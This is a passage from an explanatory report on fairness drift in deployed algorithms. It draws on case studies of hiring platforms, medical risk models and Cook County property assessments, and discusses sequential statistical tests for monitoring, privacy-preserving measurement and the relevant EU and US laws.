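| 2022 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 1.3 | 0.87 |

The ratio rose from about 0.70 to 0.87, past the four-fifths threshold, so women's relative chances improved. The gap narrowed by 5.2 points, but that overstates the improvement because falling rates account for 1.6 to 3.6 of those points, depending on which change comes first in the calculation.

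The gap between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can move in opposite directions. If men's rate falls from 20% to 10% and women's from 15% to 7%, the gap narrows from 5 points to 3, but the ratio worsens from 0.75 to 0.70. When rates are very low, the ratio can also make a small difference look large. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but their ratio is 0.5. An auditor can avoid both problems by publishing the two rates.

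The audit's explanation for the lower rates is that applications probably grew faster than vacancies. That is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher ratio. In the earlier example with two bell curves of equal spread, tougher competition lowered women's ratio. Fitted to Barcelona's 2017 rates, the same curves give a ratio of about 0.63 once men's rate has fallen to 9.7%. Something else probably changed as well, and there are several candidates:

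- **Vacancies.** Over the whole period, the ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones, so a growing share of part-time vacancies would have raised the overall figure.
- **The pool.** The ratio was 0.94 among people aged 16 to 25 but 0.77 among those aged 46 to 55, so a younger pool would have raised it too.
- **The analysts.** TalentClue lets them filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records which filters they use.
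- **The platform.** The audit found no documented retraining, but the agency can't see the vendor's matching logic, so this is weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

The audit reports these ratios only for the five years combined. The agency could standardize the yearly rates for sector, salary band, contract type and age, but not for qualifications or experience, which the data lack. Gender is missing from 24% of the records, and the platform doesn't record the profiles that a search leaves out. *Applied and Filtered* therefore concludes that the available data aren't enough to separate the effects of the pool, the platform and the analysts.

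### LinkedIn: five days of the same searches

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) studied a much shorter period in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They repeated identical searches on LinkedIn's tool for recruiters over five consecutive days and checked who stayed near the top. They worked without LinkedIn's knowledge, using a basic subscription, and collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches. Forty of the searches were plain job titles in the New York area, such as "civil engineer", and most of the others were detailed queries based on real job postings. The researchers inferred gender from first names, and their labels agreed with manual checks 95% of the time.

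They measure the churn rate, which is the share of a group's members in one day's top results who are missing from a later day's top results. If 10 women are in the top 25 on Monday and 4 of them are no longer there on Tuesday, women's churn is 40%. The table gives averages from the extended version of the paper.

| | Women, job titles | Men, job titles | Women, detailed searches | Men, detailed searches |
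|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25, one day apart | 39% | 34% | 45% | 38% |
| Top 25, four days apart | 81% | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| Top 50, four days apart | 55% | 47% | 39% | 41% |

In a statistical model that adjusted for the number of days, women's churn was 7.1 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 (p = .001) and 3.7 points higher in the top 50 (p = .006). There was no significant difference in the top 75 or top 100. The top 25 result is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of search, while in the top 50 the averages differ clearly only for the job titles.

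The results turned over very quickly, even within five days. After four days, churn in the top 25 was 81% for women in the job-title searches, not far below the roughly 89% expected if the results had been in random order every day. It's unlikely that so many people found jobs or rewrote their profiles in that time, so most of the turnover probably came from the way LinkedIn orders its results. Recruiters who repeat a search want to see new names, so LinkedIn may rotate candidates on purpose. But Behzad and colleagues couldn't tell whether any particular person had left the results because of a new job or a reshuffle, since their subscription didn't show who was looking for work.

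Five days is too short to establish a trend in fairness. With five daily values, the Mann-Kendall test is significant at the 5% level only if the values rise every day or fall every day, and even then the pattern could reflect a weekly cycle.

Women can also have higher churn than men while their share of the results stays the same. Suppose the top 25 has 10 women and 15 men, and the next day 4 of the women and 5 of the men have been replaced by others of the same gender. Churn is 40% for women and 33% for men, but the selection-rate ratio is the same on both days. Over a month, more women would appear, each for a shorter time. Recruiters would have less time to notice each woman, and a monthly ratio wouldn't show this.

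Behzad and colleagues collected data that could give a rough first look at drift over a longer period. They ran the 40 job-title searches in two rounds, from December 30, 2024 to January 28, 2025 and from February 12 to March 28, 2025. Comparing women's share of the top results in the two rounds would show whether it had changed, but they analyze only the second round, which has fuller profiles. They acknowledge that their findings might not hold over longer periods.

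### Veterans Affairs: a frozen model and an updated one

The term "fairness drift" comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, examined models that predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained the models on cases from 2013 and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, separately for women and men and for Black and White patients.

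The researchers ran two versions of each model. They left the original unchanged and used software to monitor the other version's calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have complications. When calibration got worse for patients overall, the software adjusted the predicted risks using recent cases. It did this twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

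Fairness drifted in both versions. The main results for the gaps between groups were:

| Gap | Original model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned the gap to near its initial size |
| Accuracy, women and men, mortality | Widened | Reduced the widening |
| Accuracy, women and men, pneumonia | Widened | No clear effect |
| Accuracy, Black and White patients, pneumonia | Widened | Improved accuracy for both groups but left the gap |
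| Calibration, women and men, pneumonia | Narrowed | Left a larger gap than the original model's in later years |

The calibration gap between men and women for pneumonia narrowed only because the original model got worse for men while staying about the same for women. Updating the model improved its predictions, but more for men than for women, so the gap was wider than without the update. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update based on all patients mostly reflects men's results. An auditor who monitored only the gap would have preferred the original model, even though it predicted men's risks less well.

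A wider gap also doesn't always mean that the disadvantaged group is worse off relative to the other group. In 2013, the models were already 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, so the wider accuracy gaps probably mean that accuracy for men fell further below accuracy for women.

The original model can't be the cause of the drift, because the researchers applied the same one to every case, essentially a replay with stored patient records. The remaining explanations are changes in the patients, their care or the records. The patients did change, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, and kidney failure was more common in the later cases (14.6%) than in the training year (11.5%). The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, which may reflect better care and would tend to make a model trained on 2013 data overestimate the risk.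 Davis and colleagues don't divide the drift among these causes, but the decomposition methods for prediction error would suit their data well.

They call the study exploratory, and the trend results need some caution. They tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold of .01 to compensate. They fitted straight lines to the quarterly gaps and don't mention correcting for serial correlation.

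The findings about updating only partly apply to hiring. The updates rescaled the predicted risks, which matters when a doctor acts on the risk itself or when a fixed threshold separates high-risk patients from the rest. A candidate recommender uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them all in the same way wouldn't change the ratio. Retraining a recommender can change the order, but the updates in this study didn't test that.

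### Cook County: frozen values in a moving market

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates the market value of every home, and the owner's property tax depends on that estimate. The estimates normally stay in force for three years while house prices change. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) compared the estimates with sale prices to see whether owners of cheaper homes were paying too much tax.

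The fairness measure is the slope of the log assessment ratio (assessed value divided by sale price) against the log sale price. A slope of zero would mean that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the slope was −0.46, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower. By 2020, the slope was −0.38 and the difference was about 23%, even though the assessor had not yet replaced the 2017 values.

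For example, suppose the assessor values a home at $120,000 and it sells for $100,000, a ratio of 1.2. Another home is valued at $360,000 and sells for $400,000, a ratio of 0.9. Three years later, similar homes with the same assessed values sell for $140,000 and $440,000. The ratios are now 0.86 and 0.82, so most of the disparity has gone, even though nobody has changed an assessment.

Prices in the southern suburbs did move this way. Liu tracked homes that sold more than once, which removes the effect of changes in the mix of homes for sale. By 2022, these homes sold for 2.5 times their 2015 price in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods, compared with 1.4 times in the most expensive fifth. Between 2017 and 2020, the slope flattened from −0.23 to −0.05 across neighborhoods but barely changed among homes in the same neighborhood. Uneven price growth across neighborhoods should produce this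 pattern, so the evidence that the market caused the drift is strong.

### The difference-in-differences design

The county also replaced its valuation method, starting with Chicago in 2021, then the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The old system used a separate linear regression for each township, plus manual adjustments that the office didn't document. The new one used gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible machine-learning method, and richer data.

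This schedule made a difference-in-differences design possible. The researcher measures how much the slope changed in the area with the new system, then subtracts how much it changed over the same months in areas that still had their old values. With invented numbers:

| | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with the new system | −0.40 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| Areas with old values | −0.35 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
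| Difference | | | +0.20 |

The comparison areas suggest that 0.05 of the 0.25 change in the first area would have happened without the new system, for example because cheap homes were gaining value across the county. An analyst who looked only at the first area would credit the system with the full 0.25. The comparison is valid only if the slopes would have moved in parallel without the new system. Liu checked the period before the change and found no clear sign that Chicago's trend was different.

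The estimated effect in Chicago over the next two years was 0.216, about half the size of the initial slope of −0.43. In Liu's example, the assessed value of a $200,000 home falls by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home. If the whole change comes from a lower assessment of the cheaper home, its owner saves about $660 a year in tax.

Several checks suggest that the new system caused the change in slope. The slope changed abruptly in the quarter when the new values took effect. The same administration had reassessed the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020 without the new system, and the slope moved by no more than about 0.05 either time. But Chicago received a new model, new data and a special adjustment at the same time, so the estimate is of their combined effect. With only three areas to compare, the statistical evidence is also weaker than the size of the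 effect suggests. The p-value is .03 or .08, depending on whether the analysis accounts for neighborhoods' racial makeup.

### One algorithm, different results

The same system had no detectable effect on the slope when it reached the suburbs. The estimates were 0.04 in the north and 0.01 in the south, both within the margin of error. To find out why, Liu also applied the old and new values to the same sales, which separates drift from the effect of a reassessment. The table shows every reassessment that used the new system.

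| Area and year | Slope when the old values were new | Old values, reassessment-year sales | New values, same sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| North, 2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| South, 2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Chicago, 2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| North, 2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

The change from the first column of slopes to the second is drift, which comes from prices and the mix of homes sold. The change from the second to the third is the effect of the reassessment. An analyst who compared the slope just after one reassessment with the slope just after the next would combine the two. In the north, that comparison shows almost no change from 2022 to 2025, because the slope worsened by about 0.09 while the values were frozen and the 2025 reassessment then reversed that change.

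The first reassessment in the north had little to correct, because the old values there were already fairly accurate. In the south, rising prices in cheap neighborhoods had removed the disparity between neighborhoods before the new system arrived. But the cheapest neighborhoods, which had gained 19% in 2022, gained only 4% in 2023, less than the most expensive ones. The new values were too high where prices had been rising fastest, probably because the model had learned from the boom. Liu presents this last step as a plausible account, supported by reconstructed models, because the assessor hasn't published the real model's raw predictions.

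In the southern data, a changing mix of sales also hid an improvement. Between the 2020 and 2023 reassessments, the average error fell in all five price tiers, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. The overall error stayed at about 27%, because the cheapest tier, where errors are largest, grew from 21% to 28% of sales.

### Which studies could assign a cause

The studies differ most in what the researchers knew about the model and the population:

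| System | Was the model fixed? | Did the researchers measure the population? | What cause could they assign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona Activa | Unknown | Partly, without qualifications or excluded profiles | None |
| LinkedIn | Unknown | Only the people in the search results | None |
| Veterans Affairs | Yes, in the original version | Yes, with detailed patient records | Something other than the model |
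| Cook County | The assessed values were, between reassessments | Yes, through sale prices and repeat sales | The market between reassessments, and the new system in Chicago |

The evidence for fixed weights is strongest for the Veterans Affairs models, because the researchers ran them themselves. The Jobindex researchers' statement about retraining is weaker evidence than a rerun, but better than the missing documentation in Barcelona. Cook County stored its model's outputs, whereas a frozen recommender keeps its weights and scores CVs again for every job. Liu could therefore be certain, without checking the software, that no assessed value had changed between reassessments, apart from a one-time pandemic adjustment in 2020.

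Both studies that provided evidence about cause had a true value for comparison, either a patient's outcome or a home's sale price, which a selection-rate ratio lacks. Unlike candidates, patients and homes also don't compete for a fixed number of places. The two studies are good evidence that fairness can drift under a fixed model or fixed values, but they can't be used to estimate the likely size of the effect of a changing candidate pool.

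Difference-in-differences would help a hiring company that releases an update in stages, for example to half of its job categories first. It can't explain a rise under a model that never changed, because there is no update to compare before and after. The Cook County study's comparison of old and new values on the same sales is more useful for that question, and the equivalent for a recommender is replay.

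## Running a monitor and acting on what it shows

A company can trace a change in fairness to its cause only if it has records from before the change, so it has to start collecting them while the fairness score is still steady.

### What to record each month

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Slates | The ranked candidates and their scores, whether a recruiter checked the slate, and how many people the recruiter contacted (K) |
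| Pool | Every CV that was online, with its dates and job category, and the reason people give for leaving |
| Jobs | The category of each job and the date a recruiter completed it |
| Versions | The model, text extraction software, search filters, name table and category classifier in use |
| Gender coverage | The shares of stated, inferred and unknown gender, in the pool and on the slates |

Barcelona Activa can't check whether some groups were less likely to appear in its past searches, because its platform didn't record the excluded profiles.

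Most of the effort goes into data engineering. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairness dashboard for InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform. A data scientist needed about five months to build it, largely because the company's data came from several sources. A full run on 1.78 million applications took about 46 minutes.

### Which series to plot together

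The live ratio should appear with its margin of error, the number of jobs, and women's and men's separate rates. On the same time axis, the company can plot the ratio from its fixed set of stored CVs, the ratio standardized to the first month's mix, the average K and the gender coverage. If the live ratio falls, the other series suggest where to look first:

| Fixed-set ratio | Standardized ratio | Where to look first |
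|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model or the software around it |
| Steady | Steady | The mix of occupations in the pool |
| Steady | Falls | The jobs, competition for places, or qualifications that the categories miss |

If the fall disappears among people who stated their gender, the labels are the first thing to check.

A single average can hide differences between job categories. The InfoJobs team therefore wanted both a micro-average, which gives large units more weight, and a macro-average, which treats all units equally. If one category has 1,000 candidates and a ratio of 1, and four others have 50 candidates each and a ratio of 0.6, the micro-average is 0.93 and the macro-average is 0.68.

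### Setting a threshold

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and He and colleagues found it hard to choose legally and practically appropriate thresholds, which limited the dashboard's use for automatic alerts. They recommend thresholds that each company can adjust and document, and treat a crossed threshold as a sign of risk, not proof of discrimination. A company can base its threshold on its own history. For example, the top-K ratio at Jobindex averaged 0.70, so a floor of 0.65 would make sense there.

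Small groups need more care because chance can produce large disparities in them. If a category has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, each with a 10% chance of being selected, the ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about 5% of the time. With 87 such categories, using a 0.80 threshold alone would raise about four false alarms a month. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject fairness. For example, an ordinary test needs about 3,200 women and 3,200 men for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 8% and 10%, but the average Jobindex category has only about 2,070 CVs in total.

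### Why monthly testing multiplies false alarms

The Mann-Kendall test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test on a finished series. Suppose an auditor instead runs it every month from month 10 to month 27 and raises an alarm at the first significant result. Even if the months are independent and there is no trend, the chance of a false alarm is roughly one in four. (It would be 60% if the 18 tests were independent, but they share most of their data.)

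The risk keeps growing as long as testing continues. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a monitor that is reliable at any one look from one that is reliable across all looks. The first is almost certain to be wrong eventually, while the second needs wider margins. For a rate that never changes, their formulas give a 95% margin of ±2.9 percentage points after 2,200 observations if the auditor looks once, and ±6.4 points if the auditor looks after every observation.

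In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of software that evaluates language models, a rolling version of an ordinary significance test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential method, designed for repeated testing, raised false alarms on only 3%.

### A sequential test, step by step

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe such a method. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after every observation:

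new score = old score × (1 + bet × difference)

The difference is one group's outcome minus the other's, and the bet is a number between −1 and 1 that the auditor chooses before seeing the outcomes. If the two groups have the same average outcome, the score doesn't grow on average, whatever the bet. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the auditor can check the score as often as they like and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

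This version tests for parity. The Jobindex ratio has been below 1 throughout, so the alarm would soon go off without showing whether anything had changed. Chugg and colleagues also cover tests that allow a tolerance, and a company can use the same idea to test whether the ratio has dropped below a floor. After each job, the difference is:

difference = women's share of places at the floor − women's actual share of the top K

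Suppose women are half the pool and the floor is 0.65. At the floor, women hold 0.65/1.65, or 39.4%, of the places. With a bet of 0.21, a job whose top K is 10% women multiplies the score by 1.06, and a job whose top K is 70% women multiplies it by 0.94. If all jobs are of these two kinds, the typical effect of a month with 2,200 jobs is:

| Ratio that month | Score is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.000003 |
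| 0.62 | 2.3 |
| 0.60 | 81 |

If the ratio falls to 0.60, the score reaches 20 after about 1,500 jobs, or three weeks. A ratio of 0.64 would take about 18 months to detect even with the best possible bet, because it is so close to the floor. The experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also gave ambiguous results near the threshold.

The first row of the table shows that a single normal month leaves the score so low that a later fall to 0.60 would take almost three extra months to detect. After a normal year, detection would take almost three extra years. The remedy is to start a new score every month and keep the old ones running.

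Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, uses restarts of this kind to monitor models that predict which mortgages borrowers will pay off early. Restarting weakens the guarantee from at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm to, for one of Xu's rules, an average of at least 20 months between false alarms. A stricter setting would extend the 20 months to ten years but would also delay real alarms.

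The guarantee also requires the expected ratio for the next job to be at or above the floor, whatever has happened so far. A run of construction jobs could push it below the floor. An alarm would then reflect a real drop in the ratio, but the cause would be the job mix.

### Separate alarms for separate problems

Xu uses two kinds of alarm because two problems need different responses. When interest rates fall, more borrowers pay off their mortgages early, and the lender may only need to adjust the predicted rate of early payoff. If the model's scores no longer distinguish well between borrowers who will pay off early and those who won't, the lender needs to review the model itself. To isolate the second problem, Xu takes each month's number of early payoffs as given and tests only which loans were paid off.

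Xu applied this distinction to loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, by simulating what would have happened if the relationship between scores and payoffs had never changed. The simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025. Most of the movement on a lender's dashboard could therefore have occurred without any change in that relationship. A team monitoring a candidate recommender can make the same distinction by setting one alarm on the fixed-set ratio and another on the live ratio.

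A company that monitors many series also has to account for the higher chance of a false alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to do this. The Bonferroni correction for 87 job categories raises the alarm threshold 87-fold, from 20 to 1,740, and a typical alarm then takes about 2.5 times as long.

Multiplying the scores works better when many categories change slightly, as they might after a software update. If all 87 scores are 1.05, their product is about 70, which is enough for an alarm at 20, although no single score is close to 1,740. Multiplying requires the categories to be independent, which is only roughly true when candidates compete across them. Averaging the scores works better when only a few categories change, such as when an influx of new candidates affects just one. Bharti and colleagues also provide a test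 that balances the two approaches.

### Measuring attributes the company may not see

Jobindex can infer gender from first names, but a company can't reliably infer religion, health or sexual orientation, and it generally may not collect this data for monitoring. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing such data, with a few exceptions. He and colleagues argue that the only exception likely to apply to a deployed hiring system is explicit consent. But job seekers may feel they have to agree, so their consent is rarely free enough to be valid.

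The EU AI Act has its own exception for detecting bias, but He and colleagues point out that it covers only data for training, validation and testing. A 2026 amendment extends the legal basis for some bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). When the amendment was still a proposal, He and colleagues concluded that it would not cover monitoring a deployed system's results.

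Their solution is to have an independent third party, such as a research center or nonprofit, collect the data. The company and the third party then use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint statistic without showing each other their data. The process has five steps:

1. After candidates learn the outcome of their application, the third party asks whether they want to share their data for fairness monitoring.
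2. It gives each answer a numerical code. People who decline get a dummy code, so the company can't tell who took part.
3. It adds a random number to each code and sends the result to the company. It keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original code.
4. The two parties' computers calculate the group statistics together, leaving out the dummy codes.
5. The dashboard receives only the group results, which the company can publish with margins of error.

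A simple count shows how this works. Suppose the code is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

| Candidate | Code | Random number | Company's number | Third party's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 57 | 58 | −57 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| C | 1 | 80 | 81 | −80 |
| Total | 2 | | 151 | −149 |

Neither the company nor the third party can tell from its own numbers who is a woman, but their two totals add up to 2, the number of women. Calculating selection rates takes more steps because the computers must also combine each hidden code with the company's record of who was selected. In tests on synthetic data, the results matched an ordinary calculation to about nine decimal places. Each candidate's gender stays hidden only if the two parties never pool their numbers.

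The InfoJobs trial did not test the full design. The company simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already provided voluntarily and which the GDPR does not classify as sensitive. The trial therefore shows that the calculation is practical, but not how many people would share more sensitive information. If some groups are less willing to share it than others, or their willingness changes, the measured ratio could drift for that reason alone.

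Most people in a candidate recommender's database never learn that the system considered them for a job, so the third party would have to ask everyone in the pool at some other time, perhaps once a year.

### Minimum group sizes and comparison baselines

He and colleagues say the dashboard should show how many candidates a reliable result requires, but they don't set a number. One way to set it is to choose an acceptable margin of error. If about 40% of applicants are women, a margin of ±5 percentage points requires around 370 applicants. A minimum group size also protects privacy, since the selection rate for a group of one would reveal that person's result.

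The dashboard compares each job offer with others on the platform. In one example, women were 39.39% of an offer's applicants, below the platform average of 43.30% but above the average of 35.09% for similar job titles. The comparison with similar titles is fairer to the employer because it accounts for who usually applies for such work, but it treats the existing gender gap in an occupation as normal.

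Neither difference is necessarily meaningful, because both are smaller than the margin of error, which is about ±6.6 points for the trial's average of 211 applications per offer. These figures also describe who applied, not whom the system or recruiter selected.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, to monitor them throughout their lifetime. The 2026 amendment took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that it postpones the rules for hiring systems and other high-risk uses listed in Annex III to December 2, 2027.

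Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the classification of systems as high-risk. Article 72 is in a different chapter but applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should not bind hiring systems before the postponed date either.

New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The city has enforced this since July 2023, but compliance appears low. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study in which only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report.

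Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The original would have required an impact assessment at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The new law drops these assessments, as Liu notes. It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It instead requires companies to notify people, explain adverse outcomes and offer human review. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

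| Law | When a check takes place | Would it reveal a pool-driven change between audits? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Continuous monitoring, with no set trigger for a review | Possibly, if the provider tracks fairness regularly |
| New York City | Once a year | No, only at the next audit |
| Colorado's new law | After an adverse decision about a person | Unlikely, because it requires no regular group statistics |

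The EU also requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A shift in the candidate pool would not trigger one, because the system would be the same. Based on his study of Cook County, Liu recommended timing audits by movements in the market instead of the calendar, but none of the three laws does this.

### How a recommender can change its own pool

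The recommender can itself change the candidate pool. Jobindex candidates can take their CVs offline at any time, and those who never hear from a recruiter have less reason to keep them online.

Suppose a pool of 400 women and 600 men stays the same for a year, and each month the system recommends 8.5% of the women and 11% of the men at random. After 12 months, 34% of the women and 25% of the men have never been recommended. If they all give up and leave, women's share of the pool falls from 40% to 37%, and their share of recommendations falls from 34% to about 31%. The ratio of women's recommendation rate to men's is still 0.77, because both rates are calculated from the people who remain.

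In practice, the system favors some people every month, and this can make the ratio misleading. Suppose the system only ever recommends people from a group of 170 women and 330 men, while the other 230 women and 270 men never reach a slate. The overlooked candidates eventually leave:

| | Women on the slate | Men on the slate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34 of 400 | 66 of 600 | 0.77 |
| After | 34 of 170 | 66 of 330 | 1.00 |

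The ratio reaches parity although the slate has not changed. Replaying the frozen model would give a ratio of 0.77 on the old pool and 1.00 on the new one, so an auditor would attribute the whole rise to the pool. That would be correct, but the pool changed because of whom the system recommended. Adjusting for the pool shows whether the model now treats the same people differently, but it leaves out the system's effect on who is in the pool.

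*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates such feedback loops in lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing. In the lending example, a rejected applicant applies to other banks, and the extra credit checks lower the applicant's credit score and chance of getting a later loan. This can happen even if nobody retrains the model. *FairSense* doesn't examine hiring, and Kaya and Bogers don't report why people take their CVs offline, so the size of any such effect at Jobindex is unknown.

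To check whether candidates leave because they are overlooked, a company could compare how quickly women and men leave after the same number of months without contact. It would have to separate people who found a job from those who gave up. A stronger test is to choose some suitable but overlooked candidates at random, move them up the slates, and see whether they stay longer than the overlooked candidates who were not moved.

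### The case for holding the deployer responsible

One view is that a company should be responsible for its system's outcomes whatever caused them. A qualified woman who never hears from a recruiter loses the same opportunity whether the cause is the model, the candidate pool or the mix of jobs. She can't investigate because she can't see the slates. The company has the records, and it controls the filters, the ranking and the advertising that brings people to the site.

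Requiring proof of the cause before holding anyone responsible would also reward companies for not knowing it. In Barcelona, nobody would be responsible, because the available data can't establish the cause. A company could also choose the adjustment that makes its model look best. In the feedback example, the company that drove people away would escape responsibility because the pool had changed.

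According to Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts.

### The case for letting the cause decide

The opposing view is that a company can't choose a sensible remedy without knowing the cause of a low ratio, and that blaming the company for every low ratio would encourage bad decisions. If the most sought-after women in the system find jobs and leave, the ratio falls because the service worked. Forcing the ratio back up could mean contacting women about jobs that don't suit them.

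Holding a company strictly responsible for the ratio could even discourage outreach, because outreach can lower the ratio. Suppose a campaign adds 100 women with little experience to a pool of 400 women and 600 men. The number of women on the 100-person slate rises from 34 to 36, but the ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.68.

EU discrimination law partly supports each side. He and colleagues explain that courts consider whether a practice puts people at a particular disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, whatever a fairness metric shows. Such a practice can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

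The two views are easier to reconcile if the duty to investigate is separate from the choice of remedy. A low or falling ratio is a good enough reason to require an investigation, and the company should pay for it because it has the data. The right response then depends on the cause:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| A software update lowered women's scores | Reverse or correct the update |
| Fewer qualified women register | Outreach |
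| Suitable women get no contact and leave | Re-ranking, so that recruiters see them sooner |
| The model misjudges newer kinds of CVs | Retraining on recent data |
| More vacancies come from male-dominated fields | Report ratios by job category and leave the model alone |
| Recommended women find jobs and leave | No correction |

The hardest cases are those where the investigation can't establish the cause. The feedback example is a strong argument for requiring the company to act anyway, since its own recommendations may have changed the pool. It could begin with steps that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as outreach or showing recruiters more of the suitable candidates they have overlooked. To judge whether these steps work, it should track how many women recruiters contact and how many give up and leave, because the ratio can also rise when overlooked women leave.
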